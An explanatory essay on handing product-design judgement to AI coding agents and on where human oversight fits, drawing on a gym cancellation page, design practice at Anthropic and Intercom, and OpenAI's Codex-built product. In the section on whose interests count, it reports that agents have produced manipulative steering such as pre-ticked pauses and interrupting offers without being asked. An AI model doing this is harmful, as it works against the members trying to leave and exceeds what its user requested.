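# Delegating Product-Design Judgement to AI Agents and the Role of Human Oversight

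## What is handed over when an AI agent designs a product

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little human input. People now use agents to build whole websites and applications from a few sentences of plain language, a practice that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding" in 2025. Whoever builds a product this way hands over the programming, along with many choices that designers and product managers used to make, such as which features to include, how to lay out a screen, what happens if the user does nothing, and how to label a button. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) describes how, in web design, defaults settle whatever the builder leaves unstated. These defaults are the visual patterns that the model learned in training and the platform's templates, components and themes. Lovable, one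 such platform, reported some eight million users by early 2026 and about 200,000 projects built or updated every day.

Product-design judgement means deciding what a product should do, for whom, and how it should look, read and behave, where the instructions leave these questions open. Design researchers define it more broadly. *Judgment as Coordination* (2025), a paper on how designers of data visualisations work, defines design judgement as the capacity to handle complexity, ambiguity and competing values in pursuit of a purposeful change. In *Design Judgement* (2003), Nelson and Stolterman argued that such judgement does not follow from rules of logic and develops mostly through living with the consequences of earlier choices. Designers working with AI also seem to have to judge how much to hand over. In *Tracing the Invisible* (2025), Naik, Shukla and colleagues read the reflections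 of 33 student design teams and found them weighing this decision. One team let the AI suggest a name for its app but would not trust it with anything more important.

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says an agent differs from a chatbot by working in a loop. The model plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for instructions and guardrails, and lists tools separately.) Two agents with the same model but different harnesses can behave quite differently.

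Delegation means letting an agent settle a decision that a person would otherwise have made. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as labour. A person can hand over some of these and keep others. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks from work and daily life, and many respondents wanted the AI to do much of a task while a person kept oversight or the final say. Oversight is whatever lets people direct, check, correct or stop an agent's work, before, during or after it.

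### A page for cancelling a subscription

Suppose the manager of a small gym in New York City asks an agent for "a page where members can cancel their subscription". The request is eight words long, and the agent can return a working page within minutes. To do that it has to answer a number of questions that the manager never raised:

- Where does the link to the page sit? It could go in the account menu, in the footer, or three levels down under "Settings".
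- What is the default? The membership could end at once or at the end of the paid month, and a box marked "pause for three months instead" could arrive already ticked.
- Does an offer interrupt? A half-price month could appear between the first click and the confirmation.
- What do the words say? "Cancel membership" and "Give up my benefits" can sit on the same button.
- How strongly does the text contrast with its background, and does the button for leaving stand out as much as the button for staying?
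- Can a blind member find and press that button with a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud?

Each of these questions gets an answer, even if nobody thinks about it. If the manager had asked for something "playful and engaging", the agent would have had to turn that into shapes and colours too. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026) uses this phrase as an example and gives a plausible result with purple, blue, pink and orange gradients, rounded corners and bold type, though the phrase mentions none of these.

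Some gaps cannot be seen on the screen. The manager did not say that a member may cancel only her own membership, because a person would not need to be told. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) warns that agents may miss security requirements that the request does not state.

### Four kinds of decision

A test can settle some of what the manager left open. A program can check whether pressing the button ends the subscription and stops next month's charge, and whether one member can cancel another's account by changing a number in the web address. It can also compute the contrast between text and background and check that the button has a label for screen readers. Generated websites do fail accessibility checks like these. Judging whether the page makes sense when read aloud is harder and probably requires a person to listen to it.

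Written rules govern other decisions. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Click to Cancel Rule* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026, requires businesses to make cancelling as easy as signing up and to offer it through the same medium. A business that enrols people in person must also let them cancel online. If the gym signs members up at the front desk, the agent might reasonably infer that they should cancel there too, but a page telling them to "come and talk to us" would break the rule. Fines start at $525, and the gym would owe a member whatever it charged after her first attempt to cancel. The rule permits a last-minute discount offer if it does not obstruct or unreasonably delay the cancellation.

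Such rules vary by place and change over time. A US federal appeals court struck down a similar nationwide rule in 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission has since moved to revive it (Jones Day, 2026). The rules also leave gaps. European Commission guidance holds that unsubscribing should be as easy as subscribing, but the law firm Freshfields finds it unclear what a business must do to comply. An agent can't determine from the rule's text whether leaving is still as easy as joining if it takes one more confirmation screen, so somebody has to judge.

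The agent also makes choices of taste, such as whether corners are square or round, whether the tone is warm or plain, and whether a page is crowded or airy. No test or law settles these choices. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) rated the appearance of applications from 85 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In 40 of the runs, the instructions included a prompt about design, which improved how the applications looked but had no measurable effect on how well they worked. A gym manager who learns that every test passed has therefore learned very little about whether the page looks good.

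The last kind concerns whose interests count. The gym earns more if fewer members reach the end of the page, while a member who has decided to leave wants to be out in ten seconds. The interrupting offer, the pre-ticked pause and the bright "Keep my membership" button all favour the gym, and agents have produced this kind of steering without being asked. The conflict is old. When New York City consulted on its rule, trade groups for streaming, telecoms, fitness and newspapers objected, while members of the public described their own experiences, including one customer who had cancelled a credit card to stop the payments. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, estimated that the rule would save the city's consumers up to $162.5 million a year, money that would presumably have gone to the businesses. Not every offer is a trick, though, since a member who is leaving over the price may be glad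 of a discount.

A single element can raise all four questions. One example is a gym's pale grey "cancel" link next to a bright "keep" button. A program can measure the contrast. The city's rule against obscuring how to cancel may apply. Whether grey suits the gym's style is a matter of taste, and whom the difference in brightness serves is a matter of interests. An agent that darkens the grey until it passes the contrast check has answered only the first question.

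The kind of judgement being delegated determines how the result can be checked, and so how far anyone has to trust the agent. Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks by, among other things, how easily someone can verify the result, how far success is a matter of preference, and whether anyone can undo the effects. Where verification is easy, the delegator needs little trust, since the check will catch a failure. They propose delegating only tasks that have a precise check, and splitting a task into smaller pieces until each piece has one. That works for the charge and the contrast ratio. It works less well for "is this page fair to the members?", because however finely one splits that question, some part of it is likely to remain that no automated test covers.

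Whose approval is enough depends on whether a design choice is a matter of taste or of interests. For matters of taste, such as "design a compelling logo", Tomašev and colleagues want a person to specify what is valuable and give feedback over several rounds. If the manager likes the rounded corners, her approval is more or less enough, because it is her gym. She cannot settle the pre-ticked pause alone, because she is one of the two parties whose interests are involved. Nelson and Stolterman hold that the client must judge a design's purpose and worth, and that a designer can never do so on the client's behalf. But the member who wants to leave is not the client, and she takes no part in the conversation between the manager and the agent.

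### Where a person can step in

The earliest opportunity is the specification, which describes what the agent should build. The manager could have written that cancelling takes two clicks, that no offer appears, and that the page must work with a screen reader. But she would have to know what to ask for, and tools differ in how much they help with that. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried six tools in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*. Replit requested a fuller specification when the prompt was too short, Lovable wrote out a plan before building, and ChatGPT Canvas built the site first and then described it in one line.

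Researchers have built tools that show users these hidden choices. *LEGOUI* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lists the design decisions it has inferred from a prompt, so that the user can accept, reject or add items before it draws the final screen. The 15 study participants reported more control and a better match with what they had wanted than with tools that generate everything in one go. They also had more work to do, especially when a decision was abstract or depended on other decisions. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes an agent that asks the programmer questions, keeps the answers in an editable record, and ties each answer to a specification of how the code should behave. For the gym, such a tool might help by raising one question the manager had not thought to ask herself, whether an offer should appear before the confirmation.

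While the agent works, a person can approve or refuse what it is about to do. Approving each action separately is simple enough for short tasks, but Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Claude Code can instead show the whole plan at the start for the user to edit and approve, and the user can still interrupt later. Experienced users seem to work in this looser way. They let more single steps through unchecked and interrupt more often when something looks odd, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's usage data. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave an agent wide latitude on low-stakes work but demanded a say before it did anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. By that standard, the manager could leave the draft page to the agent but require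 it to ask before publishing the page or emailing the members.

An agent can also decide to stop and ask. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by looking something up from "questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle", and trains its models to pause at those questions. Pausing at every gap would make an agent useless, but an agent has to pause at some of them to avoid guessing. The two kinds of gap are hard to tell apart, and an agent could easily take the grey link for a styling detail.

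Work must be approved at a review gate before release. The reviewer may read the code, only try the page, or look at a report from automated checks. Boussioux and colleagues note that each request typically yields one complete design without alternatives, so the reviewer has to imagine what the agent passed over. Zhou and colleagues point out that when something looks wrong, a beginner may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the prompt, the model's interpretation of it, or an assumption the model added.

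After release, people can sample pages, perhaps inspecting one in twenty, and monitor results by reading complaints or counting how many members start to cancel and how many finish. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring of outcomes from monitoring of process, which follows the intermediate steps and takes more resources. Outcome figures can mislead when the gym's interests conflict with its members'. If only half of the members who open the page complete the cancellation, the gym's dashboard may record that as excellent retention. Some decisions are also easier to correct late than others. The gym can change a colour in a minute, but a member who paid for two unwanted months has to get her money back.

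### The arguments on each side

The arguments for keeping human judgement run as follows:

- People with taste can tell a page that is right for its users from one that is merely acceptable.
- Much of what a good designer knows is unwritten, and Nelson and Stolterman hold that such knowledge is inseparable from the person who has it.
- Someone has to answer for the result and needs real control to do so; otherwise, Tomašev and colleagues warn, the person is there merely to absorb the blame.
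- A human reviewer may catch errors that the agent and its tests both missed.
- People who stop doing routine design work may lose the skill to judge it.

And those for delegating more widely:

- An agent delivers in minutes what used to take weeks of skilled effort.
- A conversation with an agent costs far less than hiring a design agency, so people who could never have paid for one can have a product.
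- An agent can apply one set of conventions to the hundredth screen as readily as to the first.
- Human design is itself often poor or self-serving: the Federal Trade Commission was already suing the retailer AdoreMe in 2017, in a case that ended with an order to give customers a simple way to cancel.

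## How design teams at Anthropic and Intercom divide the work

At Anthropic and Intercom, agents now do much of the building, while designers decide what is worth building and whether the result is good enough. Intercom makes customer-service software and had renamed itself Fin by the time Ioana (2026) wrote about its design tools in *how design gets done in 2026, part 3*. People at both companies have described this arrangement in some detail, but both companies sell AI and have something to gain from describing it favourably. Anthropic's *Claude Design* page, for instance, offers customers a tool that turns a description into a first version of a visual. Neither company's account includes a measured comparison between products made this way and products made the old way.

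### What the older sequence checked

Jenny Wen, who leads design for Claude at Anthropic, told a Berlin conference in September 2025 that designers should stop trusting the process they had learned. That process begins with user research. In *Don't "Trust the Process"* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison writes that designers then produce personas (portraits of typical users), maps of what those users go through to get something done, and wireframes (bare outlines of screens), all before anyone builds anything. In *The design process is dead*, Wen mocks the tidiness of this process as she describes the designer taking the wireframes back to users, finding the problems and drawing a more finished version. Engineers then receive mock-ups, which are detailed pictures of the screens, and build from them.

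Each step gave somebody a chance to stop a bad idea before much work had gone into it. Research could show that users did not have the problem the company wanted to solve. Drawing several options made designers compare them. A mock-up could show where users got lost before anyone wrote code, and an engineer who received the drawings had to ask about whatever they left out, such as what the screen shows when a payment fails. For the gym's cancellation page, an hour with two departing members would probably have settled whether anyone wanted to see a half-price offer.

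Teams could also follow the design process mechanically. *Lessons from Jenny Wen*, a collection of her public statements, includes a June 2024 post in which she complained that designers had become servants to the process. She has also described portfolios in which about 80% of the material documents the process. Her objection predates the tools she now uses, and teams would still need to address it without AI agents.

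### Anthropic: less drawing, more time beside engineers

In a 2026 interview for Lenny's Podcast, *The design process is dead. Here's what's replacing it*, Wen said her Berlin talk was already a little outdated. She estimated that a few years ago designers spent 60 to 70% of their time on mock-ups and prototypes, about 20% working through problems with engineers, and the rest on meetings and coordination. She now spends 30 to 40% of her time on mock-ups, another 30 to 40% working directly with engineers, and part of the rest writing code.

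These are one person's rough estimates, given in conversation. Agents may not account for the whole shift, because Wen has also changed employer and role in the meantime. She was a design director at Figma, which makes the drawing tool most product designers use. According to the interview's page, the host of Lenny's Podcast may be an investor in the companies he discusses.

Wen says engineers sped up first and designers had to follow. An engineer running several copies of Claude can turn an idea into a rough working feature before a designer has time to draw it, so the designer often arrives when a first version already exists. Wen goes through that version with the engineer and tries to explain her corrections, so that the engineer can apply the same reasoning next time without her. For example, a screen may need a button because not everybody realises that they can type a request. She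 also points engineers to the design system, the company's shared library of interface parts and rules, because Claude writes much of the code and does not always use those parts. (A team at OpenAI has gone further and written its taste into files that its agents read.) Wen then does some of the polishing herself in the code.

The other half of the job is setting a direction. Design teams used to prepare visions of a product two, five or even ten years out. Wen's now reach three to six months ahead and may be a prototype instead of a slide deck. She thinks this work matters a great deal when anyone can start building in any direction, but she finds it the hardest to make time for.

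Wen's team has kept more of the traditional design process than the interview's title suggests. A user researcher runs studies and surveys that the whole team reads. Wen still draws in Figma, mainly to try eight or ten ways of doing the same thing. Coding tools work badly for that because she gets invested in one direction and keeps refining it with Claude.

The timing of the checking has changed more. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a product that carries out longer tasks with a user's files, as a "research preview" and warned people that it had flaws. Wen thinks this is acceptable if the company then visibly fixes what users complain about, but that releasing something early and leaving it alone destroys trust. The team took ten days to go from an internal version of Cowork to a public one. Reports that it built Cowork in ten days left out most of the work, including its earlier trials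 of many forms of parts such as the to-do list and the multiple-choice questions.

Her best argument for releasing early is specific to AI products. Nobody can mock up every answer a model might give, and people find uses the designers never planned. This seems right for Cowork, but it hardly applies to a page for cancelling a gym membership, which should work the same way every time and which people use for only one purpose.

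### Intercom: pauses that nobody had planned

*How we design when the code writes itself*, Intercom's own account on Fin Ideas, reports that Claude Code writes 90% of the engineering team's pull requests (proposed code changes). This is part of a company programme called 2x, which aims to double productivity.

While engineers spent weeks writing code, Intercom's designers and product managers had unscheduled time to think, test and revise. The designers expect to lose this time when many agents work at once, which they compare to managing a hundred people who have all received their marching orders together.

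Design teams at Intercom build deliberate pauses into the work. They write tighter briefs before the agents start, review the results quickly and agree on clear criteria for good work. Agents "own the middle", meaning the build, while designers decide what to build and judge the results. The design system helps because agents and people assemble screens from the same components, and designers can prototype with the real components in an internal playground. Designers now do most of their work in code and use Figma more as a whiteboard. One designer used Claude Code to prototype the fine controls for a background tint at a level of detail that would normally have taken weeks of back-and-forth with engineers.

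It's less clear that this replaces what was lost. Fast reviews leave less time to think, and the company does not say how long a deliberate pause lasts or who can call one. It would help to know how often a pause led the team to drop a feature or send it back. If that almost never happens, the pause only delays the work. Fin Ideas also holds that a strong design system lets quality scale without more reviewing. A component library can keep buttons consistent, but it can't determine whether a button is needed. Intercom could test the claim by counting failed tasks and complaints per feature as output doubles. A rising rate would count against it.

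The two companies also disagree about whether agents widen the range of ideas. Intercom's designers expect agents to explore widely while people pick from the results, but Wen finds that working with coding agents narrows her down to one idea. Both could be true for people with different habits, but if Wen's experience is the more common one, designers will often have fewer ideas to choose from than Intercom's designers expect.

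### Choosing when anyone can make anything

Wen hypothesized to the Berlin audience that, now that AI lets almost anybody build almost any product, the skill that matters is the "ability to choose and curate", as Willison records the phrase. This could mean that people choose better than models do, which is a claim about quality, or that a person must do the choosing however capable the models are, which is a claim about responsibility.

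Wen told Lenny's Podcast that AI's taste will improve and that designers may be holding on to theirs too tightly. For now she would not hire Claude as a designer, though she thinks it does a decent first pass. Her firmer view is that somebody has to settle disagreements among colleagues about what goes into a product and be accountable for the decision, as an engineer is for code that Claude wrote. This is a view about who should answer for the result, so evidence about product quality could not overturn it. It also gives no reason to think that the accountable person chooses well.

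The claim about quality could be tested by giving several teams the same brief and the same agents. In some teams, an experienced designer would choose among the versions, and in others somebody would take the first one or draw lots. People with no stake in the result would then try to use each product for its intended purpose, and researchers would check some months later who still used it. If the designers' choices did no better, that would be evidence against the claim. If they did better only where the designer had spent time with users, user research would explain most of the benefit. The test would have to run long enough to detect changes in the reviewers' judgement, since reviewers who stop making things may get worse at judging them.

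According to *Lessons from Jenny Wen*, Wen builds an "internal model" of users and the product so that she does not have to do research or run an experiment for every decision. Experienced people in most fields work like this, and it saves a lot of time. But a designer whose model is wrong will feel just as sure as one whose model is right, so the correction has to come from outside.

In one of Wen's own stories, somebody at Anthropic built a dense prototype named Claude Studio, full of panels that displayed what Claude knew and was doing. Wen did not understand it, but she noticed that researchers and other colleagues were excited by it, and she kept paying attention. The prototype led to "skills", files that instruct Claude how to do a particular task, and Wen later took ideas from it into Cowork, such as showing users Claude's plan and the files it was reading. She would have passed it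 over on her first impression, but she changed her mind through a small piece of user research, watching what other people got out of it.

Willison also argues that teams can take more risks and explore more if a wrong design wastes only a few days of development, rather than the months it used to. He admits that he has always been a compulsive prototyper and that this conclusion suits him. His argument is still good as far as the builder's losses go, but faster development does nothing to reduce what the gym member loses by paying for two unwanted months.

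### Less time to object

In *AI Didn't Kill Design—It Exposed It*, Deocadiz (2026), a product designer with more than nine years of experience, replies to Wen. He asks how, without the design process, designers can make sure products meet people's needs. He argues that faster development leaves designers less time to raise a concern and persuade management to act on it. Because shipping a feature takes so little effort, the standard reply becomes that the team can easily change it later.

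In his experience, it often can't. Engineers have brought him prototypes before the design and product teams had agreed on the requirements or understood what users needed. Colleagues then discussed the prototype, because people find it easier to respond to something they can click. In some cases the engineers had built mistaken assumptions about users into the underlying architecture, and correcting them would have meant overhauling the app. This matters for Willison's argument because a mistake that took days to build could still take much longer to undo. Neither of them gives figures, so it's unclear how often this happens.

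Deocadiz thinks companies always held the power over design and used the old process mainly for their own goals, and he does not claim that it protected users. He thinks AI amplifies the incentives already there. On two of his own projects, both from before generative design tools, the slower pace gave him time to argue, but this only helped where someone was prepared to listen. On one, months of research and persuasion got women recognised as an integral part of the product's intended audience. On the other, he failed to talk management out of mechanics modelled on loot boxes, the randomised rewards in video games, and ended up producing an "extractive gamification system" himself.

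His worry about speed would look mistaken if teams that release first changed their products in response to designers' objections as often as teams that do research first. A company could check this by logging objections and their outcomes. The log should separate easy fixes from changes that would reduce revenue. Anthropic's designers can message Claude about a misplaced icon and have the fix ready for review soon after, but a fast coding agent doesn't make a company more willing to remove a feature that earns money at users' expense.

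### More power for designers, or a way around them

*The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design* (Budd, 2026) focuses more on what happens to designers. Budd, a former designer who now invests in startups, starts from the familiar complaint that designers can see what is wrong with a product but need other people's permission and time to fix it. In his favourable scenario, agents remove much of that dependence. A designer who spots a confusing sign-up flow can build a better one, test the wording and put it live. Budd expects there to be fewer designers overall, but those who stay to have more influence.

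Budd describes two unfavourable scenarios. In one, freedom exposes designers who were good at criticising but bad at deciding, because they can no longer blame a lack of engineering time. In the other, product managers and engineers use AI to produce designs that look reasonable, and stop involving designers early. Budd thinks many companies cannot tell great design from "plausible design", which has the right components, tidy spacing and inoffensive wording. Nobody in the meeting objects to it strongly enough to stop it. Such work would easily pass a check against a design system, which is a problem for Intercom's plan to let that system protect quality. Budd guesses that large technology companies might cut half their designers or more.

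Intercom's designers say they are taking more ownership of the front end, which fits Budd's hopeful scenario. Wen's week fits both that scenario and his fear that designers will be bypassed. She ships much more code than before, but she spends a large share of her time on features that engineers have already started and has less time to set direction. The hopeful scenario would fail if designers with full access to the code shipped only small repairs while other people still decided what to build. The fear would prove unfounded if product managers who can generate a decent screen still brought designers in at the start, and it would be much weaker if users did equally well without designers. Budd expects an uncomfortable mix of the two, a prediction that is hard to refute from any one company's experience.

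### What people say they want to keep

Designers who imagine working with agents mostly want to make the final decisions. In *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people in the UK individually for just under an hour each. The study describes them as professional designers, though seven had research job titles. Each participant worked through 21 cards about a team designing a hiking app with a fictional agent, Idy. On one card, Idy locks a tired designer out of the software for a day so that he takes a break. Cards prompted participants to suggest what Idy could do next, and some had a flap with a suggested answer for them to criticise.

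The participants were happy to let an agent organise files, summarise meetings, track earlier versions and suggest alternatives. They wanted people to keep making the creative decisions, partly because they doubted that an agent would pick up what a team had conveyed in informal conversation. How much freedom they would give the agent depended on the situation. One participant welcomed unexpected ideas during early exploration but firmly did not want them when working under pressure towards a goal. Some also wanted to keep clients out of the shared AI workspace and only let them comment, which suggests that they wanted control over other people's involvement as well as the software's.

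No one in the study used a working agent, and the story covered only the search for inspiration and early ideas. The study is good evidence of what these ten people wanted in 2025, but a preference for control alone cannot show that giving designers final authority produces better products. The researchers did not compare products designed under different arrangements.

The same limit applies to the much larger survey by Wheeler and colleagues, whose respondents were adults who had used AI, not designers in particular. Each rated nine hypothetical tasks, one from each area of life, on how much of the task an AI should do, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. Creative work averaged 1.93, close to "a moderate amount". Travel scored highest, at 2.40, and only mental health and emotional support scored below creative work, at 1.51. Only one of the five creative tasks concerned visual design, and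 a typical task received fewer than 60 ratings, so the survey provides little evidence about visual design alone.

Wheeler and colleagues use the term "bounded autonomy" for wanting to delegate the work but keep the final say. Their count of the written answers only partly supports the idea that people want this. About 66% asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the AI to do the task itself, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Perhaps the others took that right for granted. The question also went only to people who wanted the AI to do at least some of the task, so the 8.8% figure leaves out those most opposed to delegating.

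Workers may want more control than the job technically requires. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary. The experts could be wrong, since workers often know things about a job that outsiders miss. But some people like the work. In Wheeler's survey, respondents who worried that automating a task would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it automated, even after controlling for their trust in the agent. Finding the work fulfilling is a good reason for a designer to keep drawing screens, even if the screens are no better.

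## OpenAI's product built without hand-written code

In August 2025, a small team at OpenAI set out to delegate as many decisions as it could, unlike the designers in the hiking-app study, who wanted people to keep the creative ones. The team started with an empty repository (the store of a project's files and their history) and a rule that nobody on the team would write code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would write everything, including the tests, the documentation and the first version of its own instructions.

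Lopopolo (2026) describes in *Harness engineering* how he barred hand-written code from the project. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, some daily, and it also had testers outside the company.

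In *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, Lopopolo told Aakash that the product was itself an agent, for office work other than programming. He thinks this helped because the users weren't the people building it, so they gave feedback on the product rather than on how the team made it.

The team estimates that it finished in about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken, but it had no hand-written version to compare with. Most of its other figures, such as the 1,500 merged changes, measure volume and don't show whether people found the product confusing. The daily users are better evidence that the product was useful, though they work for the company that made it.

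Lopopolo told Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than he would have been writing the code by hand. Whenever Codex failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had it build that first. For example, Lopopolo wanted Codex to handle outage reports, which arrived in the chat program Slack. He could have copied each message across in seconds, but the team had Codex build a connection to Slack, which first required a safe way to store passwords. Later tasks could use both.

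### From prompt to merged change

By February 2026, Codex could take a bug from a single prompt to a finished fix:

1. Codex checks the current state of the code, reproduces the bug in a running copy of the app and records a video of the failure.
2. It writes a fix, operates the app again to see whether the fix works, and records a second video.
3. It reviews its own change and opens a pull request.
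4. Other agents review the change, some on the engineer's machine and some in the cloud.
5. Codex responds to their comments, revises the change until the reviewers are satisfied, and repairs anything that stops the software from building.
6. It merges the change. It escalates to a person only "when judgment is required".

Each change gets its own copy of the app, with its own logs and performance figures. So an engineer can ask Codex to make the app start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure whether it does.

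At first, Codex gave in to every comment from the reviewing agents, and some exchanges never settled. The team then told the reviewers to lean towards merging and to raise only fairly serious problems, on a scale where the worst grade means the change would wreck the codebase. It also let Codex postpone or reject comments. These fixes make sense for endless arguments about code, but a reviewer with these instructions would probably approve a screen that was merely confusing.

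The last step depends on Codex recognising a question of judgement when it meets one, and Lopopolo gives no test for this.

People may review a change before it is merged, but they don't have to, and by April 2026 most human review happened afterwards. Lopopolo reads a sample of the code to learn where the agents are struggling, much as the technical head of a 500-person organisation would. A person still starts each release, and a person must approve a smoke test, a quick check that the main functions work, before the app goes out to users. Some software factories go further and forbid people to review the code.

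### When corrections are cheap

Codex produces changes much faster than seven people can read them. If each change waited for a human reader, finished work would pile up, and changes left open for long start to conflict with one another. Lopopolo concludes that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", so few checks can block a merge. When a test fails only now and then, the team often deals with it in a follow-up run instead of delaying the change. He adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produced changes slowly.

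The argument compares two costs. Skipping the wait makes sense if bad changes cost less, on average, than holding up every change for review. A bad change costs the work of repairing it plus whatever harm it does before somebody notices. Agents reduce the first cost a great deal. They may even weaken Deocadiz's objection that some mistakes sit too deep in the architecture to undo, because a team can now set fifteen agents to rewriting the code. (Lopopolo does say that the worst restructuring jobs still take up much of his own time.)

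But fast repairs don't help with harm that nobody has noticed yet. An automated check can find a function in the wrong file within seconds, whereas the gym's members would pay for a pre-ticked pause until enough of them complained. Lopopolo's team was in a good position to take the risk because most of its users were colleagues, a person approved each release, and an outage would have been much less serious than at a bank. The argument seems sound for that team, but it gets weaker as users become less closely connected to the developers and have more to lose.

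### Putting taste in writing

Codex can use only the information it can find while it works. If a decision is recorded only in a chat thread, or only one engineer knows it, Codex has to proceed without it. The team therefore tried to record its judgement in the repository.

The team began with one large instruction file, which failed. The file took up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. It marked so much as important that Codex could not prioritise. It also went out of date quickly and was hard to check automatically. The team cut it to about 100 lines that point Codex to everything else. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, notes that one participant at a retreat on the future of software similarly keeps this kind of file under 200 lines.

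The short file points to a folder of documents, including ones on design, product sense and core beliefs. The core beliefs cover who is on the team, who the customers are and what the product should become over the next 12 months. Lopopolo's post lists the design and product-sense files but doesn't quote them, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they give on designing a screen.

Codex can overlook a document, so the team turned some of its own preferences into automatic checks. It had Codex write custom linters, which are programs that scan source code for breaches of set rules. These linters enforce what the team calls "taste invariants", which include a fixed format for log entries, naming conventions for data types, a limit on file length and certain reliability requirements. When Codex breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for fixing the problem.

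A rule of this kind often starts with a mistake. For instance, after an outage caused by a network request with no time limit, Lopopolo would have Codex add a limit to that request and change the reliability document to require one on every network request. A linter can then check every request in the codebase for a limit.

Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including bad ones, so poor code spreads. The engineers used to spend every Friday, 20% of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and they could not keep up. They then wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared tools instead of writing a new version each time, and checking the format of incoming data instead of guessing at it. Codex now runs background tasks that look for breaches of these principles, grade each part of the product and propose small repairs. A person can review most of the repairs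 in under a minute.

Lopopolo explained the move away from manual cleaning in a talk also titled *Harness Engineering* (2026). On Fridays, the engineers collected the problems that had made that week's changes hard to accept and looked for ways to keep them from recurring. They sorted their review comments by the role they had taken when writing them, such as front-end architect or reliability engineer, and set up a reviewing agent for each role.

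### How much of this reaches the screen

Lopopolo claims that "human taste is captured once, then enforced continuously on every line of code". This is believable for code, and nearly all his examples are about code. Most of what he calls taste is what engineers would usually call coding standards. Users never see a file's length or the name of a data type. Even the front-end rule he describes in the talk, that the components of a screen should be small and self-contained, concerns how the code is organised. A few rules affect users indirectly, since an app that starts quickly and doesn't hang is more pleasant to use.

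"Once" is also optimistic, since he told Aakash that he may have to give the same feedback two or three times before the team finds a way to prevent the problem. One of Latent Space's hosts worried that a rule written for one case would also apply where it should not. For this reason, the team lets its agents push back against instructions. Another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. The rules therefore need constant upkeep, although that probably takes less time than repeating every correction by hand.

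The same method could check some of what users see. Once somebody had objected to the first pre-ticked box on the gym's cancellation page, a linter could reject every other one. It could not determine whether a member would welcome a half-price offer, because that depends on why they are leaving, which isn't in the source code. Anthropic has tried to go beyond what a linter can check by having a model score visual design against a rubric.

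Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, raised a similar objection on Martin Fowler's website within a week of the post. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), she finds that all the team's measures serve the internal quality of the code, and that "verification of functionality and behaviour" is missing. She also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing AI can maintain code.

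"Missing" is a little harsh, since Codex does operate the app and film the result, but that mostly confirms that the app does what the prompt asked for. In her fuller article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler calls behaviour "the elephant in the room". She writes that most people who give agents a lot of freedom rely on AI-written tests and some manual testing, and she does not think the AI-written tests are good enough yet. She finds that automated checks reliably catch duplicated code and missing tests, but neither they nor AI reviewers reliably catch unnecessary features or misunderstood instructions, which are mistakes of product judgement. No check can establish that a result is correct if nobody clearly specified what they wanted.

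OpenAI's team has since worked on this gap. Lopopolo said in his talk that one engineer with a feel for the product wrote down how to plan the testing of a feature, which meant listing the app's features and the most important things that users try to do with it. A reviewing agent now checks that each user-facing change comes with such a plan and with evidence, such as a video, that the feature works. Every later change can therefore draw on the team's written judgement about users, though the list covers only the uses that somebody thought of.

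### The product manager and the designer

Two features from the project show how the written rules helped people who were not engineers. In September 2025, the product manager wanted users to be able to teach the agent lasting facts about their work, and wrote a specification for a library that would interview users and learn from their past tasks. The team discussed it at the start of the week, and by the end of the week the product manager had a working demonstration without having talked to any of the engineers about it. Customers had the feature a week later.

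The designer's feature went less well. He wanted to test whether people would understand a screen for scheduling the agent's tasks, and he thought he needed a working backend for the test. The engineers had not yet written down many of their standards, and the result was so tangled that the team removed it.

The team removed the feature because of its code, which left open the designer's actual question of whether users found the screen intuitive. To answer it, the team used a "painted door", a complete screen with nothing behind it, and recorded how people tried to use it. This lets a designer test an idea before anyone builds the rest, and Lopopolo uses the results to decide whether the feature deserves priority. It takes little work and is a rather good way to bring users back into the decision. But a click shows only that somebody was curious, and people who click on a feature that does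 nothing may be annoyed.

The rules made it safer for the designer to contribute to the codebase, but they did not replace his expertise. Lopopolo still wants him working there, and says the team needs his knowledge of the design system and his sense of how to organise information so that users get powerful tools without feeling overwhelmed.

New screens also remained difficult. In April 2026, Lopopolo told Latent Space that he spent a lot of time steering Codex when turning a mock-up of something completely new into a product people could try. He blamed himself as much as the model, because he often realised what he had left out only while watching Codex work. Better models may need less steering, as he expects, but people will still be unable to specify preferences they haven't yet formed.

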